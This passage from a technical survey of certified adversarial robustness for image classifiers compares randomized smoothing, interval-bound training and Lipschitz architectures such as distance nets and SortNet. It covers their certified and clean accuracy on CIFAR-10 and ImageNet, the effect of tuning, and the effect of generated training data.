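| ImageNet, 1/255 | 1.52 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | 3.04 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet, 8/255 | 12.2 | 3.2 |

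The converted certificate proves far more than the L-infinity task requires. At 2/255, the attacker may change each value in the frog picture by up to two brightness steps, and the pictures this allows form a box. The smoothed classifier must give the same answer throughout a ball that contains the box. This ball also includes pictures with a single value changed by 111 steps, and its volume is about 10⁹⁶⁶ times that of the box. At 8/255 on ImageNet, this would require noise with a standard deviation more than three times the full range of a pixel value.

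### Smoothing at the converted radii

At 2/255, smoothing still leads after its L2 certificate is converted to L-infinity. Salman and colleagues' 2019 classifier tops the leaderboard with 68.2%, and the best deterministic entry is CC-IBP with 63.78%. AD-CERT has since raised the best interval result to 65.08%, still three points below the smoothing result from seven years earlier.

Newer smoothing methods probably do slightly better. One-step denoising certifies 79.3% of CIFAR-10 images at L2 radius 0.25 and 65.5% at 0.5, with the same model. A certificate at L2 radius 0.435 also covers L-infinity 2/255, so the model certifies at least 65.5% of images at that L-infinity radius. Linear interpolation between the two results gives an estimate of about 69%.

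For 8/255, Bohang Zhang and colleagues (2021), a different group from the one that developed CROWN-IBP, found no smoothing paper that reported L-infinity results. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* therefore uses results at L2 radius 1.75. At that radius, adversarial training of the vote certified 24.0% of images, with a clean accuracy of 53.0%, and consistency regularization certified 25.2%, with a clean accuracy of 52.3%. The consistency regularization result used a noise level of 0.5, where the sampling cap is 1.91. At a radius this close to the cap, an image is certified only if all but about ten of its 100,000 noisy copies get the right label.

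Hedayatnia and colleagues' finetuned denoising classifier improves on both figures. It certifies 27.2% at L2 radius 2.0, and therefore at least that much at L-infinity 8/255. In Sun and colleagues' tests, reducing the L2 radius from 2.0 to 1.75 added between one and three points, so the L-infinity figure may be about 30%. Smoothing is still well behind AD-CERT, which certifies 35.84% at 8/255, and the best Lipschitz network, which certifies 41.78%. At 16/255, Zhang and colleagues credited smoothing with only 10%, which is no better than chance.

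On full-size ImageNet, the board for 1/255 has only two entries, both converted from L2. Salman and colleagues have 38.2% and Cohen and colleagues 28.6%. DensePure is not on this board, but its L2 results imply a higher figure. The conversion requires an L2 radius of 1.52, and DensePure certifies 54.6% of images at 1.5 and 42.2% at 2.0. Its certified accuracy at L-infinity 1/255 is therefore at least 42.2% and probably not far below 54.6%. Results from L2 Lipschitz networks could be converted in the same way, but LipNeXt certifies only 22.4% at L2 radius 1.0, and therefore at most 22.4% at 1.52.

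### Whether other noise would help

Since Gaussian noise suits the L2 norm, one might hope that differently shaped noise would suit the L-infinity norm and avoid the factor √d. Yang and colleagues, Blum and colleagues, and Kumar and colleagues all published results against this in 2020. For any Lp norm with p above 2, they limit what smoothing can certify in high dimension to a radius of the order of

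$$d^{\,1/p-1/2}$$

For L-infinity, 1/p is zero and the expression becomes 1/√d, the same factor as in the conversion. The three papers make different assumptions:

- Yang and colleagues assume that the certificate uses only the shares of the votes under noise.
- Blum and colleagues assume that the noise has to give a guarantee for every possible base network. Its standard deviation on almost every pixel value must then grow at least in proportion to ε√d.
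- Kumar and colleagues assume that each pixel value gets independent noise from the same distribution. For a large class of such distributions, the certifiable radius shrinks with d at least as fast as it does for Gaussian noise.

Apart from a constant factor, smoothing of this kind therefore can't do much better than converting a Gaussian certificate. The constant matters in practice because smoothing still works at radii somewhat above 1/√d. On CIFAR-10, 1/√d is 4.6/255, and smoothing certifies more than a quarter of the images at 8/255. On ImageNet, 1/√d is 0.66/255, and smoothing has useful results at 1/255. The theorems explain why smoothing gets worse as images and radii grow, but they don't give the radius at which it stops working.

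They also leave room for certificates that use more than vote shares. A rule about how much noise is necessary does not determine how much noise a classifier can tolerate. By Cohen and colleagues' argument about resolution, doubling an image's width and height can double the L2 radius. It also doubles √d, so the L-infinity radius stays the same. Higher resolution alone therefore need not shrink L-infinity certificates, as long as the additional pixels mostly repeat their neighbours.

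### Units that measure distance

An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. A unit in an L-infinity distance net instead stores a list of reference values w and outputs the largest difference between its inputs and these values, plus a bias b:

$$u(x)=\max_i|x_i-w_i|+b$$

If a picture has two pixel values, 0.5 and 0.3, and a unit has reference values 0.1 and 0.2 and no bias, the differences are 0.4 and 0.1. The unit outputs the larger difference, 0.4. If an attacker changes each pixel value by at most 0.1, neither difference can change by more than 0.1, so the output stays between 0.3 and 0.5.

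This holds for any number of inputs. If no input to a layer moves by more than ε, no output does either, so the whole network is 1-Lipschitz under the L-infinity norm. Interval bounds can widen from layer to layer in an ordinary network, but they never exceed their original width in a distance net.

An attacker can at most lower the "frog" score by ε and raise the runner-up's by ε, so the prediction is safe if the margin is greater than 2ε. At 8/255, "frog" must lead by more than 16/255, or about 0.063. A distance net certified the full CIFAR-10 test set in 1.7 seconds on an RTX 3090 graphics card.

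Zhang and colleagues proved that such networks can in principle certify every image in a training set. Their construction uses two layers. The first has one unit for each training image, which takes that image as its reference values and outputs the input's distance from it. The second scores each class by minus the distance to its nearest training image. If training images of different classes are always more than 2r apart, the correct class leads by more than 2r on every training image, so the network certifies them all at radius r.

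On CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, more than three times 8/255. Interval bounds on ordinary networks cannot match this guarantee. Mirman and colleagues found a set of three points that no such network can certify at the full radius r. However, the distance-net construction is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which memorizes its training images, so it shows that distance nets are expressive enough but does not imply good accuracy on new images.

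### Why distance nets were hard to train

The first distance nets, published earlier in 2021, certified 33.30% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. Adding a small ordinary network on top, with interval bounds for that part, raised this to 35.42%, slightly above short-warmup IBP's 34.97%. The added network also lowered clean accuracy from 56.80% to 50.80%.

Training is difficult because only the largest difference affects a unit's output. The gradient is zero for all other inputs, so each training step adjusts very few of the reference values. The original method therefore started training with a smoother unit that measures distance in an Lp norm with p = 8. It then gradually raised p to 1,000 and finally switched to the true maximum.

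The smoother units are not 1-Lipschitz. A layer with d inputs can enlarge an L-infinity change by a factor of up to d^(1/p). For the six-layer CIFAR-10 network at p = 8, the combined factor can reach about 568. Zhang and colleagues also set p back to 8 in a trained network and measured an average factor above 100 over test images. A large margin early in training is therefore almost no evidence of robustness.

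The original loss, hinge loss, stops widening a margin once it passes a threshold. With large Lipschitz factors, images can pass the threshold early and then lose their margins as p rises. By the end of training, only 1.62% of training images had a margin above the threshold.

Zhang and colleagues replaced this loss with a mixture of cross-entropy and hinge loss whose weights change during training. While p is small, cross-entropy dominates and keeps widening margins without a fixed limit. As p grows, the weight shifts to the hinge loss. They clipped the hinge loss to exclude misclassified images, which have little chance of becoming robust so late in training.

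| Loss, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss | 33.30% | 56.80% |
| Cross-entropy | 33.23% | 55.58% |
| Both, with fixed weights | 39.24% | 53.51% |
| Both, with cross-entropy fading out | 40.06% | 54.30% |

The architecture is the same in every row, so almost seven points came from the loss and the training schedule. Longer training may explain part of the gain, since the best network trained for 1,300 epochs, but the new loss still reached 39.61% with 800 epochs, as in the earlier work.

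### What earlier Lipschitz networks cannot represent

A year later, in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) asked why distance units work under L-infinity when ordinary Lipschitz networks fail. Their answer uses Boolean functions, which turn a list of zeros and ones into a single zero or one.

The logical OR is a simple example. A network takes pictures with d pixels, each black (0) or white (1), and should output "yes" if any pixel is white. An all-black picture and one with a single white pixel differ by 1 in L-infinity distance, so a certificate of radius 1/2 is possible for both.

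An ordinary network can be made 1-Lipschitz under this norm by limiting the absolute weights into each unit to a total of 1 and using activations that never enlarge a change. This makes it almost blind to single pixels, as the following steps show:

1. Start from the black picture and turn on each pixel in turn, one at a time. Add up the sizes of the d changes in some first-layer unit. Each change is at most the absolute weight of that pixel, so the total is at most 1.
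2. A unit in the next layer combines such units with weights that also total at most 1, so its d changes again add up to at most 1. The same holds in every later layer and for the final scores.
3. The lead of "yes" over "no" depends on two scores, so its d changes add up to at most 2. For at least one pixel, the lead changes by no more than 2/d.
4. To classify both pictures correctly with a margin of m, the lead has to rise from −m to m. So m is at most 1/d, and the certified radius, half the margin, is at most 1/(2d).

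With 3,072 inputs, this limit is about 1/24 of a brightness step. Neither a larger network nor a better activation function raises it. Zhang and colleagues proved the same limit for every non-constant Boolean function that depends only on how many inputs are 1, such as AND or a majority vote. For each such function, there is a dataset on which no standard Lipschitz network can certify a larger radius.

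A distance unit avoids the problem. If all its reference values are −c for some large c, and its bias is −c, it outputs the largest input, so turning on any single pixel changes the output by 1. The largest input corresponds to OR, the smallest to AND, and the k-th largest to "at least k inputs are on". Two layers of distance units can represent all of these and any other Boolean function.

MaxMin, the activation that many L2 Lipschitz networks use, also compares values, but only two at a time. A MaxMin network's depth must grow in proportion to d to represent every Boolean function of d inputs, but earlier L-infinity versions had at most four layers. One of these networks certified 2.0% of MNIST images at radius 0.3, compared with 92.64% for the first distance net.

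The theorem is consistent with this failure, but it does not prove that telling frogs from cats depends on functions like OR. The theorem applies only if the Lipschitz bound comes from limiting each layer separately. An ordinary network might escape the limit with a tighter bound on the whole network, though certification would take longer. The argument does not carry over to L2, where networks of affine layers and MaxMin activations work well.

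### SortNet

SortNet, the architecture that came out of this analysis, uses all the differences in a unit instead of only the largest. It sorts them in descending order and takes a weighted sum, using weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. If each input changes by at most ε, the value at each position in the sorted list also changes by at most ε, so the unit is still 1-Lipschitz.

The practical version gives the i-th largest difference the weight

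$$w_i=(1-\rho)\,\rho^{\,i-1}$$

With ρ = 0.3, for example, the first three weights are 0.7, 0.21 and 0.063. Differences of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 then give an output of about 0.75. With ρ = 0, only the largest difference counts and the unit is the same as in a distance net.

Sorting thousands of values for every unit would make training slow. Zhang and colleagues avoid sorting by ignoring each difference with probability ρ and taking the largest of the rest. The largest difference is the output with probability 1 − ρ. The second largest is the output if it is kept and the largest is ignored, which has probability (1 − ρ)ρ, and so on. The average output therefore equals the weighted sum. The random omissions may also reduce overfitting. A training epoch took 14 seconds, compared with 19 for the distance net.

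| CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Distance net with ordinary layers on top, 2021 | 35.42% | 50.80% |
| Distance net with the mixed loss, 2021 | 40.06% | 54.30% |
| SortNet, 2022 | 40.39% | 54.84% |
| SortNet with generated data | 41.78% | – |

The leaderboard gives no clean accuracy for the last entry. SortNet's gain over the distance net at this radius is only 33 test images, less than the standard error of about half a point. The evidence for SortNet's new unit is stronger at 2/255, where certified accuracy rose from 54.12% to 56.67%. Adding ordinary layers on top raised it to 56.94%, the leaderboard figure.

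### Why SortNet trails at 2/255

SortNet's certified accuracy at 2/255 is 56.94%, about eight points below AD-CERT and eleven below smoothing. Loose certificates account for less than one point of either gap, because SortNet classifies only 57.83% of images correctly under attack, and no verifier could certify more than that.

The network's clean accuracy at 2/255 is too low at 67.72%, less than three points above the share of images that AD-CERT certifies. A comparison with CC-IBP shows that interval methods that use attacks benefit much more from a smaller radius.

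| Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Trained for 8/255 | Trained for 2/255 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SortNet with ordinary layers on top | 54.13% | 67.72% | 13.6 points |
| CC-IBP | 53.71% | 80.09% | 26.4 points |

CC-IBP and SortNet are almost level at 8/255. At 2/255, CC-IBP can constrain its network lightly and rely on complete verification, but SortNet has to remain 1-Lipschitz at every radius. Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2021 that the 1-Lipschitz property brings little advantage at a very small radius, while the problems with optimization and generalization remain.

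The architecture probably contributes as well. SortNet's layers are fully connected, so their design does not reflect that neighbouring pixels are related or that an object can appear anywhere in the image. Zhang and colleagues suggested convolutional versions as future work. LipNeXt, an L2 network that does pass information between neighbouring pixels, offers a rough comparison. With generated data, it certifies 55.8% at L2 radius 0.424, so it should certify about 55% at the 0.435 needed for L-infinity 2/255. That is within about two points of SortNet at this radius, despite the loss from converting the L2 guarantee to L-infinity.

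SortNet does compare well with interval methods that do not use attacks. Even after retuning, IBP certifies 55.99% at 2/255 and CROWN-IBP 57.11%. SortNet also certifies the whole test set in eight seconds, whereas COLT, which certified 60.5%, took about 100,000 seconds.

SortNet is again behind on the reduced versions of ImageNet. It certifies 18.18% on TinyImageNet, where AD-CERT certifies 28.19%, and 9.54% on ImageNet64, where CC-Dist certifies 13.96%. SortNet's ImageNet64 result was a record when it appeared, 0.8 points above CROWN-IBP.

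### The families side by side

The table combines the best results of each family, with smoothing converted from L2.

| Dataset and L-infinity radius | Smoothing | Interval and relaxation training | Lipschitz networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 68.2% | 65.08% | 56.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | at least 27.2% | 35.84% | 41.78% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 10% | 24.48% | 29.04% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | at least 42.2% | – | at most 22.4% |

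The row for 16/255 uses figures from 2021. Its Lipschitz entry, a distance net, had a clean accuracy of 48.50%, compared with 36.65% for short-warmup IBP, the best interval method in the comparison.

In February 2026, De Palma still described Lipschitz methods as well known to be superior at 8/255 and named SortNet as the best 1-Lipschitz architecture. His own method, CC-Dist, averaged 35.05% certified accuracy over six runs. SortNet is 4.6 points ahead of AD-CERT even without generated data, so generated data does not explain its lead. De Palma suggests trying distillation on Lipschitz networks too.

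The usual radii include none between 2/255 and 8/255, so one can only estimate where the lead changes. The best denoising classifier certifies 54.6% at an L2 radius of 0.75, which corresponds to an L-infinity radius of 3.5/255. Linear interpolation between AD-CERT's results at 2/255 and 8/255 gives about 58% at 3.5/255, which suggests that interval training overtakes smoothing at around 3/255. The Lipschitz results, interpolated the same way, cross AD-CERT's at about 5.5/255. If these estimates are right, interval training leads on CIFAR-10 only between about 3/255 and 5.5/255, and the leaderboards cover only 2/255 and 8/255.

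## What the records cost in clean accuracy

On CIFAR-10, the current leaders' clean accuracy ranges from about 55% to 92.7%, between forty and about two points below an ordinary classifier. The public leaderboard, SoK Certified Robustness, ranks papers by certified accuracy and has no column for clean accuracy.

### The leaders next to uncertified classifiers

The table compares the leading results with ordinary classifiers. The CIFAR-10 comparison uses a Wide-ResNet with 94.78% clean accuracy, listed on RobustBench, a leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under attack. The ImageNet comparison uses BEiT large, which has 88.6% clean accuracy and is also the classifier used in DensePure. The leaders at L2 0.25 and L-infinity 8/255 have no listed clean accuracy, so those two rows show the next-best result that has one.

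| Dataset and radius | Method | Certified | Clean | Points below an ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 36/255 | LipNeXt | 81.7% | 92.7% | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.25 | One-step denoising | 79.3% | 91.2% | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 1.0 | Finetuning on bad errors | 46.6% | 75.2% | 19.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 2/255 | Adversarial training of the vote | 68.2% | 86.2% | 8.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | SortNet | 40.39% | 54.84% | 39.9 |
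| ImageNet, L2 1.0 | DensePure | 67.0% | 80.2% | 8.4 |
| ImageNet, L2 2.0 | DensePure | 42.2% | 67.8% | 20.8 |

The smallest losses are understated. LipNeXt has 512 million parameters and trained on generated images, while the ordinary Wide-ResNet is much smaller and trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. The transformer used in one-step denoising classifies 97.9% of clean images correctly when no noise is added. Measured against that figure, the loss at radius 0.25 is 6.7 points. On ImageNet at a radius of 36/255, LipNeXt has 57.0% clean accuracy, 31.6 points below BEiT large.

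Much of the loss in clean accuracy is due to certification, since adversarially trained networks lose far less. The top model on RobustBench at L-infinity 8/255 has 93.68% clean accuracy and still classifies 73.71% of images correctly under AutoAttack, while the ordinary Wide-ResNet gets 0%. Resisting known attacks at this radius therefore lowers clean accuracy by only about a point, although achieving this took 300 million generated training images. The best listed model trained without extra or generated images has 86.10% clean accuracy and 58.09% under attack. Its clean accuracy is still 31 points higher than that of SortNet, which was also trained without them.

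RobustBench includes one network with certificates, a CROWN-IBP model ranked 92nd out of 99. Its accuracy is 44.73% on clean images, 32.64% under attack and 32.24% certified. A tighter verifier could therefore raise its certified accuracy by at most 0.4 points. An adversarially trained network from 2018 on the same leaderboard has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% under attack, but no certificates.

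At 2/255 the difference is much smaller. The adversarially trained network that De Palma used as a teacher has 88.23% clean accuracy, two points more than the smoothed classifier in the table and nine more than AD-CERT, the best interval method.

### Noise and lost detail

Smoothing loses clean accuracy because noise hides details. Averaging the 100,000 noisy copies would restore the picture almost perfectly, but the base network classifies each copy separately before the vote, so it can't combine faint evidence across them.

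Suppose that nine in ten pictures of a certain kind show a frog and one in ten shows a bird. The two differ only in a ten-pixel beak, which changes each colour value of those pixels by about 23 brightness steps, an L2 distance of 0.5. A classifier can always tell them apart without noise, but when noise is added, the best possible classifier answers "bird" only if the evidence for a beak in the noisy copy outweighs the nine-to-one odds in favour of a frog.

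| Noise level | Share of the bird's noisy copies labelled "bird" |
|---|---|
| 0.12 | 94% |
| 0.25 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 4% |

At noise level 0.25, the bird picture already loses the vote. A denoiser can't change this, because no processing of a single noisy copy can beat the best possible classifier. But the two pictures are 0.5 apart, so another kind of classifier could label both correctly and certify each to almost 0.25. The error in this example therefore comes from the noise, not the radius.

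### Penalties for impossible perturbations

Interval training loses accuracy because it penalises a network for perturbations that no attacker can produce. The half-width of a unit's range is the radius times the sum of the absolute weights. A unit that detects an edge by subtracting one pixel value from its neighbour therefore gets the same width as a unit that adds them. The widths add up again in the next layer.

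For example, a filter covering three by three pixels in three colours has 27 weights. If each is 0.2 or −0.2, the filter's output range has a half-width of 0.17 at radius 8/255. If a unit in the next layer combines 576 such outputs with weights of 0.05 or −0.05, and all the ReLUs in between are on, its range has a half-width of 4.9. Training can keep the ranges narrow by shrinking the weights or turning units off. A unit that is off for every permitted picture outputs zero and adds no width. Both methods leave a simpler network that is less able to pick out details.

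Adversarial training uses only images that an attacker could produce, so it doesn't have this problem. De Palma suggests that it learns a more effective representation of the images. With methods that mix attacks with intervals, such as CC-IBP, researchers can choose how much of the penalty to accept, and they accept far more at 8/255 than at 2/255.

### A limited slope for all classes

Lipschitz networks lose clean accuracy because they are trained for wider margins. The limit on their slope does not reduce accuracy by itself, since dividing all the scores of an ordinary network by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz network with the same predictions. The margins of that network may be tiny, however, and Brau and colleagues note that a certificate is of little practical use unless training also pushes the decision boundary away from the images.

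All classes share the same limited movement of the score vector. When "cat" is the only competitor, the lead of "frog" in a 1-Lipschitz network can grow by up to √2, or 1.41, per unit of distance. When all nine other classes are equally close, the network has to raise "frog" above all of them at once, and the lead can grow by at most

$$\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{9}}\approx 1.05$$

A certificate of radius 1.0 requires a margin of 1.41, so the image must be at least 1.34 away from any point where all ten classes tie, compared with 1.0 from a boundary between two classes. With 1,000 classes, the minimum distance from such a tie rises to 1.41.

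More classes should therefore make it harder to give every picture the margin it needs. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of pictures the same size as CIFAR-10's, the largest LipNeXt reaches 63.6% clean accuracy, 29 points lower than on CIFAR-10. Ordinary classifiers also do worse with 100 classes, so only part of this drop can come from the shared slope.

### How the cost grows with the target radius

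In every family of methods, preparing a classifier for a larger radius lowers its clean accuracy. Rows with different norms or datasets are not directly comparable.

| Method and dataset | Smaller target | Clean | Larger target | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step denoising, CIFAR-10 | L2 0.25 | 91.2% | L2 1.0 | 81.5% |
| LiResNet++, CIFAR-10 | L2 0.25 | 87.0% | L2 1.0 | 68.1% |
| DensePure, ImageNet | L2 0.5 | 84.0% | L2 2.0 | 67.8% |
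| LipNeXt, ImageNet | L2 36/255 | 57.0% | L2 1.0 | 41.0% |
| CC-IBP, CIFAR-10 | L-infinity 2/255 | 80.09% | L-infinity 8/255 | 53.71% |
| SortNet with ordinary layers on top, CIFAR-10 | L-infinity 2/255 | 67.72% | L-infinity 8/255 | 54.13% |

The first two rows use the same dataset and radii. Smoothing loses about 10 points of clean accuracy between them, and the Lipschitz network loses 19.

Both LipNeXt models have two billion parameters. The one that Hu and colleagues trained for radius 1.0 classifies 41.0% of clean images correctly, slightly less than the 41.2% that the other certifies at 36/255. It also certifies a smaller share of the images it gets right, 55% compared with 72%.

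### Tuning for both accuracies at once

Most certified-training papers report a single network per radius, so their comparisons depend on how each author weighed clean against certified accuracy. The original MTL-IBP paper tuned its 2/255 network for the sum of clean and certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues tuned theirs for certified accuracy alone, and it has 1.2 points more certified accuracy but 1.3 points less clean accuracy.

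Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compared whole Pareto fronts instead. A network belongs to a method's front if no other network found for that method is at least as good on both accuracies and better on one. They tested IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP, all with the usual seven-layer network, as follows:

1. Define the settings to search. These include the learning rate, the length of the warm-up, the training radius, the strength of the attack and the weight each method gives to its interval loss.
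2. Train a network with one combination of settings. Measure its clean accuracy and estimate its certified accuracy with fast, incomplete verifiers.
3. Fit one statistical model to each accuracy. Use both to choose the next combination by how much it should enlarge the area under the front.
4. Stop after 100 trials, repeat the search with two other random seeds, and merge the three fronts. This makes 300 trials per benchmark.
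5. Run complete verification on networks from the merged front, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

To save computation, the search excluded networks with very low clean or certified accuracy, such as those below 60% clean or 40% certified accuracy at 2/255.

Kaulen and colleagues list two points from each front, chosen for comparison with earlier papers. The table shows certified accuracy first, then clean accuracy.

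| CIFAR-10 | Retuned by Mao and colleagues | Front, higher certified | Front, higher clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, 2/255 | 55.99% / 67.49% | 55.99% / 69.18% | 55.54% / 71.40% |
| CROWN-IBP, 2/255 | 57.11% / 67.60% | 60.94% / 76.33% | 59.86% / 76.78% |
| SABR, 2/255 | 63.61% / 77.86% | 64.44% / 80.15% | 64.11% / 81.96% |
| MTL-IBP, 2/255 | 64.41% / 78.82% | 64.54% / 79.87% | 63.99% / 79.95% |
| IBP, 8/255 | 35.28% / 48.51% | 35.35% / 50.98% | 35.09% / 52.59% |
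| CROWN-IBP, 8/255 | 32.59% / 48.25% | 34.41% / 52.47% | 33.77% / 55.11% |
| SABR, 8/255 | 35.34% / 52.71% | 34.96% / 54.93% | 34.26% / 56.06% |
| MTL-IBP, 8/255 | 35.41% / 54.28% | 35.27% / 54.18% | 34.49% / 55.29% |

At 2/255, CROWN-IBP improved most. Kaulen and colleagues say its clean accuracy rose by nearly 6% over the best earlier result, but by their figures it rose by 5.3 points over the original paper, from 71.52% to 76.78%, while certified accuracy rose by 5.9 points. Their clean accuracy is almost 9 points higher than that of Mao and colleagues' version.

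When Kaulen and colleagues merged the four fronts at 2/255, only SABR and MTL-IBP networks remained. SABR is better at high clean accuracy. MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy, but its lead is only 0.1 points, and training the same configuration with different random seeds gave standard deviations of up to 0.5 points. CC-IBP, which they tested separately, performed about as well as MTL-IBP.

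At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the merged front, and the differences between them are small. According to Kaulen and colleagues, IBP and CROWN-IBP certify the most images when clean accuracy is high, while SABR and MTL-IBP are better when certified accuracy has priority. The table doesn't show this because its points come from other parts of the fronts. Plain IBP from 2018 is competitive with methods published five or six years later, so most of the apparent progress at this radius came from tuning.

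Kaulen and colleagues found the largest improvement on TinyImageNet. MTL-IBP reached 30.67% certified and 39.75% clean accuracy there, compared with 27.73% and 35.97% for Mao and colleagues. Its certified accuracy is also 2.5 points higher than AD-CERT's, with almost the same clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the distillation methods of 2026 still have slightly higher certified accuracy than the new fronts. At 2/255, CC-Dist reaches 64.60% certified and 81.55% clean accuracy, compared with 64.11% and 81.96% for the SABR network.

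### Which settings mattered

IBP and CROWN-IBP gained from more training on the ordinary loss. Later papers had dropped the gradual shift from that loss to the worst-case loss as unnecessary, and Kaulen and colleagues found that this had held both methods back. CROWN-IBP also did better at radius 2/255 when the final mixture of bounds gave more weight to the tighter relaxation, but at 8/255 it needed almost pure interval bounds.

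The size of the small box strongly affected the trade-off for SABR, as did the weight of the interval loss for MTL-IBP. Changing only that weight can give a good front if the other settings are already well tuned. Kaulen and colleagues tried 20 values of the weight with the original paper's other settings, and the resulting front was similar to the one from their full search, which did better in places at 2/255.

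### Tuning on the test set

Kaulen and colleagues call the common practice of tuning on the test images clearly problematic, but they followed it in their main comparison to stay comparable with earlier papers.

To measure the effect, Kaulen and colleagues set aside a random 20% of the training images, repeated the search using those images for tuning, and evaluated the results on the test set. The fronts were strictly worse for all four methods at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255. They conclude that earlier papers substantially overestimated how well these networks work on new images. If the networks in the repeated search also trained on 20% fewer images, the smaller training set could explain part of the difference.

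### Ranking by certified accuracy alone

Certified accuracy partly reflects clean accuracy, because a network can't certify an image that it misclassifies. But it doesn't show whether the network classifies the uncertified images correctly, which can matter more than the difference in certified accuracy. In Kaulen and colleagues' results at 2/255, the best MTL-IBP network has certified accuracy 0.43 points higher than the SABR network with the highest clean accuracy, but its clean accuracy is 2.09 points lower.

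If a share p of all images comes from an attacker, the accuracy that a network can guarantee is

$$(1-p)\cdot\text{clean accuracy}+p\cdot\text{certified accuracy}$$

Of these two networks, MTL-IBP guarantees more only if p is above 83%. SABR is the better choice for anyone who expects fewer attacks, even though it ranks lower.

Smoothing has the same problem with noise levels. In Sun and colleagues' rerun of one-step denoising on CIFAR-10, increasing the noise level from 0.25 to 0.5 raises certified accuracy at radius 0.75 by 2.9 points but lowers clean accuracy by 13.1 points.

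### Fronts for smoothing and Lipschitz networks

Nobody seems to have published a comparable study for smoothing or Lipschitz networks, with many methods tuned for both accuracies under the same budget. Published results give only a rough picture. Among the CIFAR-10 networks without generated data that Hu and colleagues compare, the LipNeXt with 256 million parameters is best on both accuracies at 36/255. At 108/255, four networks are on the front:

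| Network | Clean | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|
| AOL Large | 71.6% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 73.3% | 47.1% |
| LipNeXt, 64 million parameters | 81.5% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | 85.0% | 43.3% |

AOL would rank first by certified accuracy at 108/255, although the smaller LipNeXt is only 3.1 points behind and has almost 10 points more clean accuracy. Different authors tuned these networks for different goals, so systematic tuning could change the Pareto front as much as it did for CROWN-IBP.

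A front would be easier to compute for denoised smoothing than for Lipschitz networks, because without finetuning, each new noise level would need only another certification run. Each new point for LipNeXt or LiResNet++ would require training another network.

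## Differences between entries that the ranking hides

Two entries on the same leaderboard can differ in training data, network size, the number of test images, and the reliability of the code that computed the certificates. Training data matters most. On CIFAR-10 at L2 36/255, training the same network with generated images raises its certified accuracy by three to nine points, while LipNeXt leads BRONet by only 3.4 points. On ImageNet, smoothing papers test so few images that their results have a sampling error of about four points.

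### Training data

Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, trained four kinds of Lipschitz network on CIFAR-10 with and without generated images. The leaderboard lists their two best results under the title "Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models", apparently an earlier version of the paper. The diffusion model that produced the images was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. Each epoch used 50,000 images, 30% real and 70% generated, so it took no more computation than an epoch on the original data. Altstidl and colleagues varied the pool of generated images from 50,000 to 10 million and trained for up to three times as long as in the original papers.

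The table shows their results together with like-for-like comparisons for three newer networks. Both figures in a row come from the same architecture.

| Network | Board | Real images only | With generated images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet++ | L2 36/255 | 69.2% | 78.1% | 8.9 |
| BRONet | L2 36/255 | 70.6% | 78.3% | 7.7 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | L2 36/255 | 73.2% | 79.2% | 6.0 |
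| LOT, 40 layers | L2 36/255 | 64.39% | 69.05% | 4.7 |
| LiResNet, 18 blocks | L2 36/255 | 65.21% | 68.12% | 2.9 |
| SortNet without dropout | L-infinity 8/255 | 36.50% | 41.78% | 5.3 |
| L-infinity distance net | L-infinity 8/255 | 34.00% | 37.53% | 3.5 |
| SortNet with dropout | L-infinity 8/255 | 39.72% | 41.32% | 1.6 |

The gains are larger at larger radii. At 108/255, generated images raise LipNeXt from 43.3% to 54.9% and BRONet from 42.5% to 54.5%.

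The 5.3 points for SortNet overstate what generated data adds to the record. SortNet needs dropout, which limits overfitting by randomly ignoring inputs during training, when it has only real images. The fair comparison is between the best SortNet with generated images and the best without, which differ by 2.1 points in the rerun, or 1.4 points using the originally published 40.39%. The record network, at 41.78%, may also be mislabeled. It seems to be a distance net trained with SortNet's recipe, because without dropout SortNet's units are the same as a distance net's.

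Altstidl and colleagues found that generated images help most where a network does much better on its training images than on test images. LOT gains mainly by classifying more test images correctly. SortNet's clean accuracy hardly changes, but its certified radii grow. Longer training helps only with the generated images. Tripling the number of epochs raised the largest LOT network's score from 67.58% to 69.05% with generated images and left it at about 64.5% without them.

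Generated images can be better training data than real ones. Hu and colleagues' LiResNet++ reached 75.4% certified accuracy when trained on generated images alone, six points more than with real images alone. They suggest that generated images are easier to classify on average. A Lipschitz network has limited capacity, and it uses much of it on outliers and borderline cases when trained on real images.

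The 78.1% also does not come from CIFAR-10 data alone, because they filtered their generated images with an ordinary classifier that had been pretrained on 940 million photographs. They discarded the 20% that it classified with the least confidence, which added only 0.3 to 0.4 points.

It is unclear how much more data would help these networks. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement by Prach and Lampert, who found that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 grows with the logarithm of the training set size, by about 5% per doubling. If this means percentage points and holds for generated images, adding a million of them to the 50,000 real ones amounts to 4.4 doublings and should raise accuracy by about 22 points. The gains in the table are far smaller. Altstidl and colleagues saw almost no improvement beyond a million generated images, whatever the size of the network. Either the growth slows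 well before a million images, or a generated image adds much less than a new photograph.

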